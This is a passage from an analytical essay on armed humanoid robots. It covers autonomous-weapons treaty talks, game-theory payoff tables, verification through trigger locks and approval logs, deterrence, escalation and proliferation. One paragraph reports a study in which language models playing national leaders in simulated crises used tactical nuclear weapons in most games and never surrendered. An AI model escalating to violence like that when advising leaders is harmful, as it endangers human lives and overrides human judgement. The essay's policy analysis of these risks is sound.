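There is less evidence of Russian military humanoids. In 2017 Russian officials released a video of a humanoid called FEDOR firing two pistols, but its best-known mission was a trip to the International Space Station in 2019. Russia also has armed ground robots. Its Uran-9, a small unmanned tank, did badly in Syria in 2018, when operators repeatedly lost contact with it. In March 2024 Russia sent tracked robots with grenade launchers into an attack near Avdiivka, where Ukrainian drones destroyed them. The V2U drone described earlier supports Pathak's warning better than any Russian humanoid does.

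Ukraine's defence ministry announced a grant competition for humanoids on 1 July 2026, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster 5 Kanal. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who runs Brave1, cited progress in China and the United States as a reason, in Censor.NET's *Ukraine to fund development of humanoid robots*. The ministry's announcement, *Brave1 launches new grants for defense technology projects*, offers more than 100 million hryvnias for "breakthrough technologies". Humanoids would share this money with flying buggies, laser air defence, radars and defences against glide bombs. The total is about $2.4 million, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new grant list reads like map of war*. The whole sum would buy 16 Phantoms at $150,000 each.

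Ukraine spends far more on simpler machines. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine is first country to fund combat humanoid robots* reports that its forces had received 1,028 ground robots worth $11.7 million through one online marketplace by mid-2026. One Phantom costs as much as 13 of these robots, which average about $11,400 each. In April, Ukrainian forces for the first time captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. By mid-July, wheeled and tracked robots had carried out more than 66,000 missions that year, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots* (2026).

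If China builds humanoids and a tracked robot or a drone can beat them more cheaply, the United States should build that instead. This is a problem for the argument that America must match its rivals.

### Which governments would accept binding rules

*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement and about a dozen against. But the opponents include the United States, Russia and Israel, which are among the countries whose restraint would matter most.

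Russia was the most hostile country at the November conference in Geneva. Bot Mutiny reported that diplomats had told the Guardian that Russia was stalling in bad faith while the Americans were looking for a compromise. The United States mostly wants each country to set its own controls within the law of war, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). Ukraine was among the countries that said they supported or were open to a new protocol, but it has also funded autonomous drones and simulations for testing autonomous weapons, according to its Ministry of Defence's *Up to UAH 100 million for breakthrough AI solutions*. These positions can be consistent, since a country at war may want everyone to stop but be unwilling to stop alone.

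China was in the same group as Ukraine, according to the Guardian. The American side said that Xi Jinping and Donald Trump also discussed human control over autonomous weapons that week. These signs are encouraging, but Russia was almost certain to block a binding mandate, so China could support one with little risk of having to obey it. China's definition of the weapons also matters. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it described an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that, among other things, nobody can stop once it has started. A Phantom with an off switch wouldn't fit that description, even if it chose every target.

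### Two payoff tables

Game theorists use tables to show how one country's best choice depends on what another does. In the tables below, "arm" means using robots that choose human targets by themselves. "Hold back" means requiring a human to approve each attack, so a country can hold back and still own thousands of remotely controlled Phantoms. The scores are invented and run from 4 for the best result to 1 for the worst, with the American score first.

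In the first table, autonomy gives a large military advantage.

| | China holds back | China arms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by arming, whatever China does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if China arms. The same is true for China, so both arm and get 2, although each would get 3 if neither armed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise not to arm can't solve it alone because each side gains by breaking its promise.

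Enforcement can remove the incentive to cheat on a treaty. Suppose two countries sign one, and a country that cheats scores 4 if the other doesn't notice but 2 if the other finds out and arms too. If the chance of getting caught is *d*, cheating scores 4 − 2*d* on average. Keeping the treaty scores 3, so cheating scores less than keeping the treaty once *d* is above one half.

In the second table, each country would rather not have these weapons, perhaps because it worries about friendly fire or losing control of its own robots.

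| | China holds back | China arms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US arms** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now the best American choice depends on what China will do. If the chance that China holds back is *p*, holding back is worth 1 + 3*p* on average and arming is worth 2 + *p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. If being the only one to hold back were worth −5 instead of 1, *p* would have to be above about 88 per cent. A treaty can work by making each side confident enough that the other will hold back, and neither has a reason to cheat as long as that confidence lasts.

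In both tables, the United States should arm if China is certain to. Pathak's claim that rivals won't hold back therefore supports arming, but only if they would arm whatever America does. In the second table, China might arm mainly because it expects America to. By arming, America would then bring about the threat it meant to answer.

### Which table is closer to reality

Armies could partly test which table is more realistic by running an exercise with heavy jamming, in which one force lets its robots choose targets and an otherwise identical force requires human approval for each shot. The first table would be more realistic if the autonomous force usually won easily, and the second if the forces did about equally well or the autonomous one kept shooting its own side.

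China's openness in November would be much better evidence that it prefers mutual restraint if it also agreed to a definition that covers robots with an off switch and let inspectors check them. American generals could provide similar evidence by resisting autonomous fire even when they were free to use it.

Different pairs of countries may also be in different situations. Russia and Ukraine are at war, and Russia's conduct in Geneva fits the first table. The United States and China aren't fighting each other, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They had no way to check that promise, so it fits the second table better, though perhaps neither country wanted to automate its nuclear weapons anyway.

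### Checking what a robot is allowed to do

Both tables show why verification matters, but verifying these weapons would be unusually hard. A Phantom whose operator decides when to fire and one that chooses its own targets can have the same cameras, hands and rifle. An inspector could watch a soldier control a Fuxi with Norinco's equipment and still not know what the robot would do after the soldier took off the headset. Even if the inspector examined the robot's software, the owner could install a different version the next day.

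Governments also wouldn't want to show an enemy their targeting software, because the enemy could learn how to fool it. One alternative is a sealed lock on the trigger that opens only when an operator sends a coded signal. Inspectors could cut the radio link and check that the robot couldn't fire. The robot could also keep a tamper-resistant record of each approval, which investigators could examine after a suspicious killing. But the record would prove only that somebody pressed a button, and a government could refuse to hand it over or could replace the lock.

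A ban on all armed humanoids, including remotely controlled ones, would be easier to check than a ban on only autonomous ones. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles banned all ground-launched missiles within certain ranges, so inspectors didn't have to work out whether each one carried a nuclear warhead. A ban on all armed humanoids would prohibit Pathak's product, along with a military use of robots that most treaty supporters would allow. Such a treaty can still fail, as the missile treaty did when the United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

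A weapons ban can work even with weak verification. Armies appear to have kept to the ban on blinding lasers, although it has no inspectors. Compliance is easier when armies don't think they are giving up much.

### Would a robot army frighten anyone?

Deterrence depends on whether an enemy believes it would lose more than it could gain by attacking. Robots might help because their owner could send them into a fight without losing soldiers, which makes a threat to use them more believable. An enemy that destroyed 1,000 robots also couldn't hope that voters in the owner's country would demand a withdrawal, as they might if 1,000 soldiers had died.

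But soldiers can deter an attack partly because they can die. The United States keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea, and North Korea knows that killing many of them would make it very hard for an American president to stay out of the war. Losing 28,500 Phantoms would be expensive, but it wouldn't put the same pressure on a president to fight.

Pathak's comparison with nuclear weapons has another weakness. Nuclear deterrence works best when neither side can destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack, for instance because some are hidden on submarines. If an enemy found a flaw in Phantom's software, it might disable 100,000 robots at once. Each side could then be tempted to attack first, so the robots would make a crisis more dangerous.

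*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a RAND Corporation study (Wong and colleagues, 2020), used a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia to explore how autonomous systems might affect deterrence and escalation. The speed of the systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. The researchers also thought that replacing crewed forces with machines might weaken deterrence, because it could signal less commitment. A single game played by experts can identify dangers but can't show how likely they are.

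### When fewer soldiers would die

The main argument against Pathak's prediction is that leaders will go to war more readily when their own soldiers are safe. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots told the BBC that autonomous weapons lower the barrier to war.

The War Powers Resolution generally requires a president to end "hostilities" within 60 days unless Congress approves them. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that bombing Libya wasn't "hostilities", partly because American forces faced little danger and no US ground troops were involved. In autumn 2025 the Trump administration made a similar argument about its attacks on suspected drug boats, which had killed more than 60 people. It said that drones carried out most of the attacks and that the boats' crews couldn't endanger Americans. If that reasoning holds, a president could fight for months with armed Phantoms without asking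 Congress.

American drone strikes are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. By the government's count, the United States carried out 473 strikes against suspected terrorists outside its main war zones between 2009 and 2015, mostly with drones. It is unlikely to have sent ground troops on that many raids into countries such as Pakistan and Yemen. But without drones, it might have used crewed aircraft or cruise missiles for some of the strikes, so we can't tell from the total how many happened only because drones were available.

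A greater willingness to fight is sometimes good. Belgium withdrew its peacekeepers from Rwanda in 1994 after ten of them died, while the genocide was under way. A government with expendable robots might have kept its force there. But robots would also make it easier to start a foolish war, and a leader who expects few casualties may not think hard about whether a war is worth fighting.

Machines can make a fight easier to stop once it has started. For *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran experimental games in which the lost aircraft was either crewed or a drone. Participants were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft on risky missions, but they retaliated less strongly when the enemy shot down a drone. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and Trump called off a planned strike because he thought killing about 150 people would be disproportionate.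 Six months later, after a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, the United States bombed the militia it blamed and, within days, killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani.

Those cases suggest that robots could make small clashes more common but less likely to escalate. However, the evidence concerns drones that people control, and two incidents are too few to be conclusive. In May 2025, by contrast, India and Pakistan sent hundreds of drones at each other, and the fighting grew to include missile strikes on air bases before a ceasefire on the fourth day.

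### Machines reacting to machines

Autonomous robots could lose the advantage that Lin-Greenberg found, because his participants had time to decide how to respond to a lost drone. Suppose American and Chinese robots face each other across a disputed line, and one mistakes a raised tool for a gun and fires. If every robot in the fight draws in another each second, there are 32 robots fighting after five seconds and 1,024 after ten. A supervisor who needs five seconds to react has to stop a small battle, while one who needs ten has to stop a large one. (The numbers are invented, but any chain of automatic responses would have this problem.)

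Something similar happened in the American stock market on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped push share prices down sharply within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange automatically paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. Nobody can pause two armies at once the way an exchange can pause all its traders.

The armies could still agree on safeguards beforehand, such as keeping their robots several kilometres apart. They could also program a robot not to return fire when only the robot is in danger, which is the kind of restraint Arkin hoped for.

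AI might also advise the leaders in such a crisis. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, and no model surrendered. The result is worrying, but no real lives were at stake, the games were designed around nuclear escalation, and newer models may behave differently. The study has little bearing on whether Phantom would shoot too soon in a doorway, but it is better evidence against letting software decide how a government should respond to the shot.

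### Police, repressive governments and armed groups

Other buyers may get armed robots even if the great powers deter each other. Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts but aren't yet widespread, according to KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes them as already "spreading fast". Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told NPR that individuals, armed groups and criminals can easily buy or even build some autonomous weapons.

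Drones are a more urgent danger than humanoid robots. They caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, according to UN figures that NPR reported. Both the army and the paramilitary force it is fighting use them. Those drones were only partly autonomous, but an armed group that can buy dozens of them has little reason to save for a more expensive humanoid.

A ban on exporting Phantom wouldn't do much to stop armed robots from spreading. Chinese companies sell most of the world's humanoids, and the cheapest already cost less than $10,000. Someone could attach a gun to a civilian model, much as the Chinese army did with its robot dogs. Majumdar reported in *PLA demonstrates robotic dogs for reconnaissance, combat* that the two dogs at the Cambodian exercise weighed only about 15 and 50 kg. Software may spread even more easily than the robots. If thieves copied a program Foundation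 had developed to choose targets, they might adapt it for cheap drones without needing a Phantom.

In 2016, Dallas police used a remotely controlled robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. The police, rather than the robot, decided to detonate the bomb. San Francisco, Foundation's home city, briefly approved a policy in 2022 that would have let police robots use deadly force, then reversed it after protests. Humanoids could make such uses more tempting if they can handle stairs and doors reliably. Van Rooijen also finds the human shape "extra worrying" because people who get used to friendly robots at work may not recognise the danger of an armed one.

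Armed robots would appeal to a repressive government because they obey orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed. Robots wouldn't have refused. Remote control offers some protection against this kind of abuse, since thousands of human operators could still say no. If the robots choose their own targets, a ruler needs the loyalty of far fewer people.
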